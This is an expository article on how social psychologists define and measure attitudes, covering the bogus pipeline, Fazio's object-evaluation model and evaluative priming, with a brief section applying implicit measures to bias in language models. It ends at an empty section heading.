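# Attitudes as object-evaluation associations, and the use of implicit measures to study bias in language models and their users

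## What an attitude is and why asking is not enough

In social psychology, an attitude is a summary evaluation, good or bad, that someone associates with an object. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes by asking people about them. From the 1980s, some also built tests to infer attitudes from how people perform on another task, often from differences of a fraction of a second in response time. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, a sorting task from 1998 that helped bring the phrase "implicit bias" into everyday use. Since 2017, researchers have adapted such tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and have used related methods on the people who use chatbots. All of this work is motivated by doubts about whether questionnaires measure attitudes accurately, which psychologists have had for nearly as long as they have used questionnaires.

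### Attitudes and how psychologists measure them

An attitude object is the thing a person evaluates, and it can be almost anything. Anthony Greenwald's *What cognitive representations underlie social attitudes?* (1990) lists friends, political candidates, ethnic groups, abortion rights and God among its examples. Russell Fazio's *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (2007) treats an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it, which can be strong or weak. One of Fazio's examples is the "yuck" that comes with the thought of a cockroach. The thought that cockroaches have six legs is only a belief, because it involves no evaluation.

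An explicit measure is a direct question about someone's attitude, as when a waiter asks whether you liked the soup. Greenwald illustrates the versions psychologists use with attitudes toward social psychology. The respondent marks a point on a line between "bad" and "good", or rates on a five-point scale how far she approves of the statement that social psychology is hopelessly out of date.

An implicit measure infers an attitude from performance on some other task, such as grading essays. In an experiment published in 1974, Landy and Sigall had men grade an essay that came with a photograph of the woman who had supposedly written it. The men gave higher grades when the woman was attractive, especially when the essay was poor. The researchers could infer the men's attitude toward her from the grades without asking what they thought of her.

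Reliability and predictive validity are standards for both kinds of measure. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. A kitchen scale is reliable if it shows the same weight each time for the same bag of flour. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts other judgments or behaviour. A driving test has it if its results predict how safely people later drive. A reliable measure can still fail to predict behaviour. In 1937, Corey compared scores on a highly reliable scale of attitudes toward cheating with an objective measure of behaviour and found a correlation of .02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

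### Words and deeds

In a more famous study that preceded Corey's, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States in the early 1930s with a young Chinese couple, at a time when hostility to Chinese people was common. Without telling his companions, he kept notes on how hotels and restaurants received them. They visited about 250 establishments, and one refused them service. LaPiere later wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports these figures and traces how psychologists interpreted the episode over the next seventy years.

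The study is weak as an experiment. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk. The letter was about a whole category of people, while the clerk saw two particular travellers accompanied by a white American. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue that most readers have also drawn the wrong lesson from the study. They argue that the true attitude is the tendency to act in a certain way, so the visits revealed it and the questionnaire measured it incorrectly.

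If "attitude" means a tendency to act, attitudes and actions agree by definition, and nobody can ask whether one leads to the other. Fazio objects to such definitions because they assume an answer to a question that research should settle. It seems better to define an attitude as the evaluation alone and then study when it shows in behavior.

In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that had measured both an attitude and some behaviour toward its object. The correlation between the two was typically about .15 and seldom above .30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so attitudes typically accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour, and seldom more than 9 per cent. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to have little or no relation to behaviour than a close one.

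Some of this gap arose because researchers often measured a broad attitude, such as one toward religion, and then tried to predict a narrow act, such as going to church. In Davidson and Jaccard's 1979 study, women's general attitude toward contraception correlated only .08 with their use of the pill, while a more specific measure correlated .57. Armitage and Christian report that attitudes also predict behaviour better when they come readily to mind or concern something that matters to the person. Fazio concludes from decades of research that attitudes and behaviour are sometimes related.

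A low correlation between reported attitudes and behavior doesn't prove that people misreport their attitudes. They may report them accurately but act on something else, such as politeness or the wish to fill a room for the night. But they may also misreport them, and there are good reasons to expect this on sensitive subjects.

### A machine that could not read minds

Asking people about their attitudes is not enough, mainly because of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. *The Bogus Pipeline* (Jones and Sigall, 1971) describes several ways in which this and other habits distort ratings. Raters give others the benefit of the doubt and choose a mildly positive number to avoid revealing what they think. They want the experimenter to find them normal and mature, or they guess the hypothesis and try to support it. Some do not care and tick the middle.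 Behaviour is also ambiguous, since people may be generous to someone out of pity as easily as out of liking. Bodily signals were not much use either. Sweat on the skin might show that a person was aroused, but not whether the arousal was pleasure or disgust.

Jones and Sigall's solution was to rely on people's belief in a machine that didn't actually work. They retell an old story about a prince who sent suspects one at a time into a room to pull a donkey's tail, after telling them that the donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled it. The prince had dusted the tail with black powder, and he identified the thief by his clean hands, since only the thief had avoided pulling it.

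Sigall and Page used an electromyograph, an instrument that records faint muscle activity, in an experiment with 60 white male participants. Each man first filled in a short opinion questionnaire and left it on a table near a slightly open door, where an accomplice in the corridor could copy his answers. Half the men then sat at a console with electrodes on their forearms. The experimenter explained that the machine could detect a man's first, undistorted impulse to turn a wheel toward one end of a scale or the other. To convince each man, he read out the questionnaire items again, and each time the needle swung to the answer the man had given earlier, because the accomplice was moving it from the next room. In the standard procedure, the participant could also try to fool the machine on one item, and failed.

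For the actual measurement, the experimenter named 22 traits and asked each man to predict what the machine would show about how well each trait fitted "Americans" or, for other participants, "Negroes", the usual word at the time. The men in the comparison condition rated the traits on ordinary forms. The results for two of the traits are below, on a scale from −3 (uncharacteristic) to 3 (characteristic).

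| Trait and group | Ordinary rating | Predicting the machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Honest", Americans | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| "Honest", "Negroes" | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| "Lazy", Americans | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| "Lazy", "Negroes" | −0.73 | 0.60 |

When they answered on paper, the men rated Black people more favorably than Americans in general, but they reversed that order when connected to the machine. Their ratings of Americans went up, so the machine had not simply put them in a harsher mood.

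Jones and Sigall saw at least two possible explanations other than that the machine got the truth out of people. First, a man unsure of his own feelings might err on the harsh side, since it is less embarrassing to confess to bigotry and turn out fairly tolerant than to claim tolerance and turn out bigoted. As they point out, this does not explain why Americans were rated more favorably under the machine. Second, people in the two conditions may have been answering different questions. Someone who has to predict how a machine will read his physical reactions may report his gut feeling, or what he has heard about the prejudice that everybody supposedly has, while someone filling in a rating form gives his considered view. Both answers could be honest. Jones and Sigall added that the considered view might well be the better guide to how he treats people.

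Later evidence at least partly supports the truth-telling account. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, pooled 31 studies and found a reliable shift consistent with people giving less socially desirable answers. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, who studied when a bogus pipeline makes people's reports of their own smoking more accurate, found that more people admitted to smoking frequently under the procedure. Smoking makes a stronger case than prejudice because how much someone smokes is a matter of fact, which people have little reason to exaggerate, whereas there is no comparable fact against which to check a rating of honesty.

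A more basic limit is that the method still relies on self-report. However frightening the machine, the participant has to examine his own feelings and rate them.

### What response time can reveal

Memory research offered a way to find a link between two ideas without asking anyone about it. In the first experiment of Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, twelve high-school students looked at two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed "yes" if both were English words and "no" otherwise. Some word pairs were common associates, such as NURSE and DOCTOR or BREAD and BUTTER. The experimenters shuffled the same words to make the other word pairs, such as NURSE and BUTTER.

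The students took 855 milliseconds on average to say yes to associated pairs and 940 to say yes to shuffled ones. Eleven of the twelve showed a difference of more than 30 milliseconds. They made no more mistakes on the pairs they answered faster, so carelessness does not explain the difference. Word length and familiarity cannot explain it either, because the shuffled pairs contained the same words. The remaining explanation is the relation between the words, which had no bearing on the task.

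Meyer and Schvaneveldt tentatively suggested that people check the two strings one after the other, and that memory stores related words close together, so a person who has just retrieved "nurse" can retrieve "doctor" faster. Whatever the exact mechanism, a difference in response time can reveal an association that the person was not trying to report.

The same reasoning applies to attitudes. If "cockroach" is linked to "bad" in someone's memory much as "nurse" is linked to "doctor", then seeing the first word should speed up judgments about the second. Pairings that match the association are called compatible, and those that run against it are called incompatible. The score is the difference in speed between them. However, the 85-millisecond difference is evidence only that "nurse" and "doctor" are linked, not of whether the link came from a childhood in hospitals or from television. Similarly,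 a link between a social group and "bad" could reflect the person's own dislike or an opinion she has often heard but does not share.

### What "implicit" means

The word "implicit" has two uses that are easy to confuse. It can describe a test that measures an attitude indirectly, without asking about it, or an attitude that the person does not know she has. The essay graders took an implicit test in the first sense, whether or not they knew that looks were swaying them.

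Greenwald noticed that many of the strongest effects of attitudes occur when people are attending to something else. He compared them with memory experiments in which a past event affects performance even though participants are not asked to recall it. He argued that in such cases an attitude affects the response without the person being aware that it is active, and he proposed that psychologists measure attitudes with methods borrowed from that research. The proposal was a good one, and it does not depend on the claim about awareness. A score on such a test cannot establish that claim, since someone who openly hates cockroaches would presumably show it on a speed test as well.

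Greenwald admits in his article that when he reviews a manuscript for a journal, he likes it more if it cites his work and less if it does not. He is aware of this reaction, but it is involuntary and he finds it hard to stop. Fazio allows for such cases, holding that an evaluation can become active without the person intending it, whether or not the person is aware of it. From here on, "implicit measure" refers only to the procedure. Whether people know about the attitudes it detects is a separate, empirical question.

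### Language models and bias

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The nurse picked up" it might give "the" a probability of 0.5, "her" 0.2 and "his" 0.03 (invented figures). To write, the program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on a large amount of human writing. Developers then usually train the model further to make good answers more probable and harmful ones less probable, which produces an aligned model. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working written before the final answer.

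When asked whether it is prejudiced against older job applicants, an aligned model will give the kind of reply that its training made likely, and developers care a good deal about that reply. Like the replies to LaPiere's letters, the model's denial is a self-report and may be a poor guide to how it ranks actual applications. A person who denies a prejudice may be hiding it, but a model's denial and its rankings can disagree without any concealment, because training can change its output on one kind of request and leave its output on another largely unchanged.

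"Bias" can also mean two things, for both people and models. It can mean a stereotyped association, such as linking "nurse" more readily with women than with men, or unequal treatment, where two people who differ only in the group they belong to get different decisions. A recruiter may associate nurses with women, partly because of who works as a nurse, and still score applications fairly, particularly if someone has removed the names. An employer who rejects everyone with a career gap may turn away many mothers without associating mothers with anything bad. In a model, a researcher can measure the association by comparing the probabilities of "her" and "his" in a sentence about a nurse. To find unequal treatment, she has to submit the same application under a woman's name and a man's and compare the decisions.

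## Fazio's model of attitudes as object-evaluation associations, 1982-2007

In 1982, Fazio, Chen, McDonel and Sherman proposed that an attitude is a link in memory between an object and a person's evaluation of it. Fazio and others spent the next 25 years testing the idea and defending it against psychologists who doubted that people store attitudes at all.

### Attitudes as knowledge

Fazio regards an attitude as a piece of knowledge like any other. Most people know, for example, that ants are small but strong. An observer can't see that knowledge, but she can ask a man about it or watch how he braces himself to lift a box with an ant in it. She can find out whether he likes single-malt scotch in much the same way.

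Many psychologists called attitudes "hypothetical constructs". Some meant that an attitude is only a convenient label for a pattern in what people say and do, while others believed in a hidden force that steers behaviour. In 1963, DeFleur and Westie asked whether this second group had made a discovery or merely "discovered a name". Fazio answered by describing the hidden part as a link between an object and its evaluation, which researchers can time, strengthen and weaken.

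The evaluation can come from beliefs, feelings, past behaviour or a mixture of them. A woman may dislike a restaurant because she thinks it overpriced, because she was once sick there, or because she notices that she hasn't gone back in a year and infers that she dislikes it. She may have reasoned her way to the evaluation or absorbed it without trying. In Fazio's model, the result in each case is a summary that she can use without reviewing what it was based on.

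Fazio's objection to definitions that include behaviour applies to Gordon Allport's well-known 1935 definition of an attitude as a state of readiness that influences a person's responses to everything related to the object. Taken literally, this means that the woman has no attitude toward the restaurant if she eats there cheerfully whenever her boss chooses it. On Fazio's definition she still dislikes it, and a psychologist can ask why the dislike does not show. One reason may be that the link between the restaurant and her negative evaluation is weak. Fazio's MODE model adds that people with enough motivation and opportunity to deliberate can override even a strong link.

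### From no attitude to an inescapable one

People will answer survey questions about things they have never considered. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes", and Fazio and his colleagues turned his distinction between attitudes and nonattitudes into a continuum. Olson and Fazio (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, illustrate the nonattitude end with a person who is asked to evaluate the left pane of his office window. He has no existing evaluation of it, so he has to make one up, even if he only shrugs. They illustrate the other end with a smoker who craves a cigarette as soon as he sees one.

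The same object can fall at different points for different people. A college basketball fan has strong feelings about dozens of coaches and players, while someone who just fills in a tournament bracket once a year has no opinion of any of them.

Fazio says that at the strong end, the evaluation becomes active automatically when the object appears. By "automatic" he means that the person cannot prevent it. It happens even if the person is busy with something else.

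### Timing the answer

Researchers usually measure the strength of an association by timing how long someone takes to answer a direct question about the object. Fazio, Williams and Powell (2000) explain in *Measuring Associative Strength* that people answer faster when they already have an evaluation to report than when they have to construct one. The question is an explicit measure, but the researcher infers the strength of the attitude from the response time rather than asking the respondent to report it.

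Fazio and Williams took this method to a shopping mall in the summer of 1984. Shoppers listened to recorded statements, including one that Ronald Reagan would be a good president for the next four years, and pressed one of five buttons from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A marker on the tape started a timer when the candidate's name played. After the November election, the researchers telephoned the shoppers to ask how they had voted. Attitudes toward Reagan predicted nearly 80 per cent of the variance in voting among shoppers who had answered quickly, compared with 44 per cent among those who had answered slowly. Since fast and slow responders could give the same rating, response speed added information about how well a shopper's attitude would predict their vote.

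A direct question makes people search their memory, so a fast answer may not mean that the evaluation would come to mind without the question. Fazio and colleagues checked this with brand names, where they could tell right answers from wrong ones. They compared how quickly students confirmed that a brand belonged to a category, such as toothpaste, with how much seeing the category name helped other students recognise the brand as it emerged from a block of dots. The two measures correlated substantially, which is good evidence for the method, though a link between "toothpaste" and a brand is not an attitude. For attitudes, the main support comes from evaluative priming experiments, in which objects that people evaluate quickly have more effect on their judgments of the words that follow.

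### How links gain and lose strength

If strength is a property of a link in memory, practice should increase it. In one of the 1982 experiments, people who copied their own ratings of new objects onto several forms could later state their attitudes faster than people who had not. Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, had people express an attitude zero, one, three or six times on a survey. Repetition shortened response times, though not by an equal amount with each expression.

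People who repeatedly rate an object also see it repeatedly, so they may simply become quicker at recognising it. Jones and Fazio's *Consumer Choice Behavior* describes later experiments that addressed this objection. Participants saw every object equally often, but they were asked whether they liked some objects and were asked a different question about others, such as whether the object was animate. The liking questions strengthened attitudes more, so the cause was practice at evaluating the object.

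Fazio reports two other sources of attitude strength. People answer faster about objects they have handled themselves than about those they have only heard described, and faster when they have inferred their attitude from something they chose to do than from something they were told to do. But *A method for tracing attitude formation* varied direct experience, choice, feedback and the need to form an attitude, and its reaction-time task mostly failed to show the expected effects on accessibility. Repetition seems to be a more reliable way to produce a strong attitude in a laboratory.

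Links can also weaken. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (2007), in *The deautomatization of accessible attitudes*, give the example of a new dishwasher, which delights its owner for a few weeks but is then seen only as a machine that washes dishes. To reproduce this effect, they had students watch words such as "holiday" and "disease" slowly emerge from a block of dots, press a key when they recognised each word and say it aloud. Each word appeared 40 times, and the students never had to evaluate it. In a later priming task, unpractised words sped up judgments of adjectives that matched them in being good or bad, but the practised words did not.

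A second experiment tested whether 40 repetitions had worn out the words' meaning, as happens when a person repeats a word until it sounds like noise. Some students judged each word good or bad all 40 times, and those words kept their effect. This suggests that the loss came from not using the evaluation. It is less clear whether the old link weakened or the students learned the competing response of saying the word.

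A third experiment, with 60 presentations, tested whether the loss lasts. The loss appeared in the 16 people who returned the next day. Among the 20 tested immediately, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and the two groups did not differ reliably. The effect probably lasts a day, but 16 people is a small sample.

### What a strong attitude does

Objects attract more attention when people have strong attitudes toward them. Roskos-Ewoldsen and Fazio briefly showed people six objects arranged in a circle, and people noticed more of the objects toward which they had accessible attitudes. This happened even when their task was to identify a letter or number in the middle of the circle. Such objects also slowed people's visual searches when used as distractors.

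Attitudes also affect how people classify what they see. A cup of yogurt is both a snack and a dairy product, and Jones and Fazio suggest that someone who cannot digest lactose will see it mainly as a dairy product, because that category has a strong evaluation attached to it. *Attitude accessibility as a determinant of object construal and evaluation* (Young and Fazio, 2013) supports this idea with experiments in which making people's attitudes to fitness more accessible led them to judge foods more by how healthy they were. An attitude toward one thing can thus change how people evaluate another by changing which of its features matter to them.

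Accessible attitudes also have drawbacks. Houston and Fazio asked people to rate the scientific quality of studies on capital punishment. Their opinions on capital punishment correlated below .18 with their ratings if their attitudes were less accessible, and between .44 and .58 if they were more accessible. Opinion accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings at most in the first group, and between 19 and 34 per cent in the second. In another set of experiments, some people repeatedly rated how attractive they found a photograph, while others estimated the subject's height. Those who had rated attractiveness were later worse at noticing changes to the photograph, apparently because their existing evaluation made the altered face seem familiar.

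Strong attitudes also seem to be less affected by what a person happens to be thinking about. Chaiken and Baldwin (1981) asked people which environmental behaviours they had performed, but used the words "occasionally" and "frequently" so that some people ticked many green acts and few wasteful ones, and others the reverse. Most people do most things occasionally, so the wording largely determined their answers. Respondents then judged their own environmentalism by what they had ticked, but only if they had earlier given inconsistent answers on two measures of their attitude, one based on beliefs and the other on feelings.

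In Hodges and Wilson's 1993 study, people reported an attitude, explained their reasons for it, and then reported it again. The reasons that are easiest to put into words are often unrepresentative of the attitude, and many people shifted their attitude to fit them. Those who had answered quickly the first time shifted less, although their reasons were no more representative than the others'.

### The case for construction

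Other psychologists draw almost the opposite lesson from how easily answers shift. Schwarz and Bohner (2001) argue in *The Construction of Attitudes* that an attitude is a judgment people make when they need one, from whatever information comes to mind. They cite an experiment on General Colin Powell, who was widely respected in the United States. People who were asked which party he had joined were reminded that he was a Republican, and they then rated the Republican Party more favourably. People who were asked which party had invited him to run for president, an offer he declined, rated the Republican Party less favourably. The first question led people to count Powell as part of the party, while the second led them to compare the party unfavourably with him. If people had simply looked up a stored opinion of the party, the question should not have affected their ratings.

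This view can account for both stable and fast answers. People who draw on similar information on two occasions will reach similar judgments, and a person may answer quickly because everything she knows about the object supports the same judgment. The 1984 voters fit this explanation rather well. If everything a shopper knew about Reagan was favourable, she would approve of him quickly in July and reach the same verdict in November, whichever facts she recalled. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, explains the effect of direct experience in the same way. People who have played with a puzzle give ratings that better predict how long they will play with it later, because they are thinking of the same activity both times.

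The more damaging evidence concerns attitude strength. If strong attitudes are stored and weak ones constructed, the context of a question should affect strong attitudes less. Krosnick and Schuman tested this prediction in more than a dozen experiments and found no support for it. Schwarz notes that strong attitudes do resist persuasion. He explains the difference by arguing that people scrutinise somebody else's arguments but take a thought prompted by an earlier question for their own.

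That explanation fits Hodges and Wilson's results less well. Their participants supplied the reasons themselves, yet people with more accessible attitudes still resisted them. The conflict may have more to do with measurement. Krosnick and Schuman relied on people's reports of how intense, important or certain their attitudes were, and such reports are only weakly related to one another. Hodges and Wilson timed the answers, which may measure a kind of strength that self-reports do not capture, but one favourable study cannot establish that this kind of strength protects attitudes from context in general.

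### Infinite regress and failure to learn

Fazio has two arguments against the view that people always construct their evaluations from scratch. The first is that it leads to an infinite regress. Suppose someone evaluates an unfamiliar car by noticing that it is quiet, cheap to run and ugly, and combining these points into an opinion. To do this, she also has to evaluate quietness. If she must construct that evaluation too, she needs evaluations of whatever quietness brings, such as easy conversation, and then of whatever conversation brings. Eventually she has to reach something that she has already learned to regard as good or bad.

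This argument works against anyone who denies that memory contains any evaluations, but it does not show that she has a stored evaluation of the car. The chain may end in a liking for comfort, and she could still form a new opinion of the car every time she sees it. Or the chain may end in an immediate feeling rather than a memory, since people can have such feelings about things they have never encountered before.

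Fazio's second argument is better because it applies to the car itself. A small child adds two balls and two balls by counting them. After enough practice, she knows that two and two make four without counting. It would be odd if people learned sums this way but had to work out every evaluation again each time.

The rehearsal experiments suggest that people do not forget their earlier evaluations. When people had to choose quickly between objects, their hearts and blood vessels reacted less if they had already practised evaluating those objects, which suggests that the choice took less effort. Schwarz can reply that repeated use makes the underlying information easier to retrieve, so people construct the evaluation faster the second time. That explanation is less plausible for the people who only copied their ratings from one form to another. They had no need to think about the objects' features,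 so they presumably practised the evaluation itself.

Hardly anyone defends the extreme position. Schwarz and Bohner adopt it "for the sake of the argument" and call it unrealistic, because people can remember that a film was boring without remembering anything that happened in it. They also say they know of no data that clearly show which of the two accounts is right. Schwarz accepts that people may recall an earlier evaluation and use it as one input when forming a new one.

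Fazio accepts that people construct attitudes toward new or unimportant objects. He also regards every spoken or written answer as a construction, because the respondent has to interpret the question and the scale. He accepts, too, that people can categorize the same object differently at different times. For example, someone might see chocolate cake as a treat at a celebration but as a fattening food on the way to the gym.

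Both sides agree that people remember some evaluations and work out others. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what to call an attitude. Schwarz thinks that general principles of judgment explain all the findings, so psychologists do not need a special entity in memory. He suspects that they keep the idea because, like everyone else, they prefer to explain behaviour by something inside the person rather than by the situation. He also argues that a useful evaluation should change with circumstances. Fazio replies that a stored evaluation is useful because people do not have to start again each time. Schwarz doubts that any experiment could settle the matter, and he is probably right about the general question. But the evidence favours Fazio on the narrower question of whether people store evaluations of at least some objects.

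### Attitudes as patterns of activity

When Fazio first proposed the model, psychologists usually pictured memory as a web of separate items, with an evaluation attached to an object. He says the model does not depend on this picture. It also fits connectionist models, in which many simple units pass activity to one another through weighted connections. Each weight is a number that determines how much activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next, and the network learns by adjusting these weights. Language models are networks of this general type, with billions of weights.

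A very small network with invented weights shows how a network might hold an attitude. Three input units respond to "brown", "six legs" and "scuttles", and their connections to a single output unit have weights of −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. A cockroach activates all three inputs, so the output is the sum of the weights, −0.9, which represents a strong dislike. The network calculates this dislike afresh each time, as Schwarz would expect, rather than retrieving a stored entry "cockroach: bad". But it learned the weights from past experience, which is what matters to Fazio. He stresses that this learning makes a network respond in roughly the same way whenever it receives similar inputs.

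The same three weights also produce evaluations of objects that are new to the network. A brown, six-legged beetle that sits still scores −0.4, so part of the dislike carries over to it. People also evaluate new objects automatically. Schwarz cites this as evidence against stored attitudes, while Fazio attributes it at least partly to resemblance to familiar objects. In a connectionist network, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

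Context can be another input. If the model has a unit for "behind glass in a museum" with a weight of 0.6, the cockroach scores −0.3 in a display case and −0.9 on the kitchen floor, with the same weights in both cases.

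## Evaluative priming and the role of motivation, 1986-2001

In 1986, Fazio, Sanbonmatsu, Powell and Kardes developed evaluative priming, which tests for attitudes in much the same way that Meyer and Schvaneveldt had tested for links between words. The first word or picture is the prime, and the word the person judges is the target. Psychologists argued for the next fifteen years over why the test works and whether it detects weak attitudes as well as strong ones. Meanwhile, Fazio's group used it to estimate the racial attitudes of individual students, and the estimates did not match the students' answers to a questionnaire.

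### A trial, step by step

Fazio (2001) describes the procedure in *On the automatic activation of associated evaluations*. The word "cockroach" appears on a screen. The experimenter has told the participant to remember this "memory word" and say it aloud at the end of the trial, supposedly to make the main task harder. An adjective such as "disgusting" or "appealing" then appears, and the participant presses a key marked "good" or one marked "bad" as fast as she can. The computer records how long she takes.

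Participants were not asked what they thought of a prime such as "cockroach", and thinking about it would not have helped them. Good and bad adjectives followed each kind of prime equally often, so the prime did not predict the correct key. Participants still responded faster when the adjective matched their own evaluation of the prime.

This happened when the adjective appeared 300 milliseconds after the start of the prime, but not when it appeared after 1,000 milliseconds. If people had been deliberately recalling their opinions of cockroaches, the extra time should have helped them. Fazio concludes that the evaluation comes to mind without effort, and that it either fades within a second or people suppress it because it is irrelevant to their task.

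In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the primes separately for each participant. Each participant first judged a long list of objects as good or bad, as quickly as possible. The objects they judged fastest became their strong primes, and the slowest became their weak primes. Only the strong primes produced the effect, which is what the model predicts if attitudes are links of varying strength.

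Objects that people judge quickly may differ from the others in other ways, such as being more familiar, so the third experiment created the difference in attitude strength. It used objects that almost everyone agreed about but that earlier participants had been slow to judge. Participants expressed their attitudes toward half of these objects several times. They saw the names of the other half equally often, but only said whether each word had one syllable. The rehearsed objects had a larger effect on responses to the adjectives that followed. The others had a smaller but statistically reliable effect, which later became a problem for the claim that only strong attitudes become active automatically.

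The basic effect was robust. Other researchers obtained it with photographs, with line drawings and with words flashed too briefly for people to notice. One experiment used smells as primes, selecting ones that each participant found pleasant or unpleasant.

### From milliseconds to a score

To measure how much a prime helps, a researcher has to know how fast the person would respond without it. In *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes* (1995), Fazio, Jackson and colleagues first had people judge each adjective after a row of asterisks, which gave a baseline time for each word. The facilitation score is the baseline time minus the response time after the prime, so a positive score means the prime sped up the response. The times below are invented and are in milliseconds.

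| Adjective | After asterisks | After "cockroach" | After "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disgusting" | 640 | 600 | 690 |
| "appealing" | 650 | 700 | 615 |

For "cockroach", facilitation is 640 − 600 = 40 on the bad word and 650 − 700 = −50 on the good one. Subtracting the bad-word facilitation from the good-word facilitation gives −90, which indicates a negative attitude. For "puppy", facilitation is −50 on the bad word and 35 on the good one, and the same subtraction gives 85.

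A prime can also slow people down whatever they think of it, because they have to look at it and remember it. Suppose that "cockroach" added another 100 milliseconds to both of its times. Facilitation would then be −60 on the bad word and −150 on the good one, but the difference would still be −90. Researchers therefore interpret the difference between good and bad words rather than either number alone.

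### Two explanations of the effect

In their 1986 paper, Fazio and his co-authors were vague about what happens between the prime and the key press. They suggested that activation spreads in memory from the object to its evaluation. Once "cockroach" has partly activated "bad", a person needs less additional activation to recognise a word that means little more than "bad". Some readers took them to mean that all good things are connected to one another in memory, so that "flower" would help people recognise "cake". Fazio says he never held this view.

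The main rival explanation is response competition, according to which "cockroach" prepares the person to press the "bad" key. This speeds her response if the target is "disgusting" and slows it if the target is "appealing", because she then has to hold back one response to make the other. Psychologists had long known of a similar conflict in the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green.

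Dirk Wentura tested this account in 1999 by looking at the next trial. A person who sees "death" and then has to judge "wise" must suppress the response "bad". If the next target is "lonely", she needs the response she has just suppressed, so she should be slower than usual. Wentura found this delay, which spreading activation does not obviously explain.

Klinger, Burton and Pitts (2000) varied the question that participants answered about target nouns. Participants had to respond very quickly, and they saw the primes too briefly to notice them. When they judged whether the noun was good or bad, they made more mistakes on mismatched pairs such as "rat" and "bunny". When they judged whether it was animate or inanimate, it mattered whether prime and target were both animate or both inanimate, but no longer whether they were both good or both bad. A prime seems to interfere when it suggests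 the wrong answer to the question the person is answering.

The best evidence for spreading activation comes from tasks with no "good" or "bad" key. Sanbonmatsu, Osborne and Fazio had people identify adjectives as they emerged from a block of dots. People recognised an adjective sooner when it and the prime were both positive or both negative. Fazio and colleagues noted in their paper on associative strength that this was especially true when the prime was an object that participants could evaluate quickly. Because participants had to identify the adjective itself, a tendency to answer "bad" could not have helped them.

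Fazio thinks that spreading activation and response competition both contribute. The 1986 targets were near-synonyms of "good" and "bad", which makes spreading activation plausible. In later experiments the targets were often nouns, or adjectives unrelated to the prime, and he attributes those effects largely to response competition.

Later research has given more support to response competition. *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition* (Rohr and Wentura, 2022) reviews experiments in which people only read the target aloud, so no "good" or "bad" response could compete. In early studies, people read the target faster after a matching prime, but Klauer and Musch found no such effect in five later experiments. In six experiments by Glaser and Banaji, people were faster on mismatched pairs, perhaps because they automatically corrected for a prime they had been told to ignore.

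Attention may explain some of this inconsistency. In an experiment by Spruyt and colleagues, participants sorted the targets on three-quarters of the trials and read them aloud on the rest. One group sorted them into good and bad, and the other into people and objects. On the reading trials, primes that matched the target in value helped only the group that sorted by good and bad. Another team twice failed to replicate a later version of the experiment, but the average effect across all five experiments was reliable, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Critics have also suggested that participants carried the habit of sorting into the reading trials.

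Both explanations start with the prime bringing an evaluation to mind, so this dispute matters less for measuring attitudes than for deciding whether the evaluation is "automatic". Participants in the standard task have spent several minutes deciding whether words are good or bad, and they may evaluate the primes because they are already evaluating the other words. Rohr and Wentura conclude that people evaluate a prime involuntarily when evaluation is relevant to what they are doing, but not whenever they see a word. Wentura has been on one side of this debate since the 1990s, but the failures to find the effect come from several laboratories.

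### Do weak attitudes count?

John Bargh, Shelly Chaiken and their colleagues thought Fazio had overstated the importance of association strength. In 1992 they reported priming effects even for objects that people were not especially quick to evaluate. After an exchange of papers the following year, both sides accepted that stronger associations produce larger effects, but they still disagreed about why.

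Fazio's participants had always thought about their attitudes shortly before the priming task, because they had just judged the whole list of objects or rehearsed their attitudes toward some of them. Chaiken and Bargh suggested that this temporarily boosted strong associations. To test the idea, they had some people wait two days between judging the objects and doing the priming task. Association strength affected priming for people who went straight on to the task, but not for those who had waited. However, the test of whether the delay changed the effect of strength gave a p-value of .11. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine, so the result is weak support for their idea.

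In *The Automatic Evaluation Effect*, Bargh, Chaiken and colleagues (1996) had participants read the targets aloud instead of judging them good or bad, since that judgment might itself encourage people to think in terms of evaluation. Participants read a target faster when the prime matched it in valence, and the effect was no larger for primes that evoked strong attitudes than for those that evoked weak ones.

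Fazio found the idea of a temporary boost puzzling, because recent thought should help weak attitudes more than strong ones. Someone who struggles to decide whether she likes an object learns something new when she decides that she does, but someone who has always hated cockroaches gains little from saying so again. Powell and Fazio's repetition experiment fits this reasoning, since people's responses sped up more after the first few times they expressed an attitude than after later ones.

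He also had evidence that the strength of an attitude matters long after people have stated it. In one study, people evaluated objects such as snakes, puppies and hot fudge sundaes. Their speed predicted the size of the priming effect that pictures of the same objects produced three months later. In another, people rehearsed their attitudes toward either baseball players or gamblers. A week later, those who had rehearsed their attitudes toward baseball players were more likely to classify Pete Rose, who was known as both, as a baseball player.

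Fazio suggests that a clearly printed target word in the reading task is so easy to read that no prime can help much. He cites an experiment in which De Houwer, Hermans and Spruyt found a reliable effect for strongly good and bad primes when the target word was hard to see, but not when it was clear.

Fazio's argument is stronger. A temporary boost cannot last three months, and the reading experiment is weak evidence about strength because other laboratories have had so much trouble finding any effect with that task. But Bargh and his colleagues were right that a task that asks people to evaluate things may not show what they do when they aren't asked to.

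### A shared stereotype or a personal evaluation

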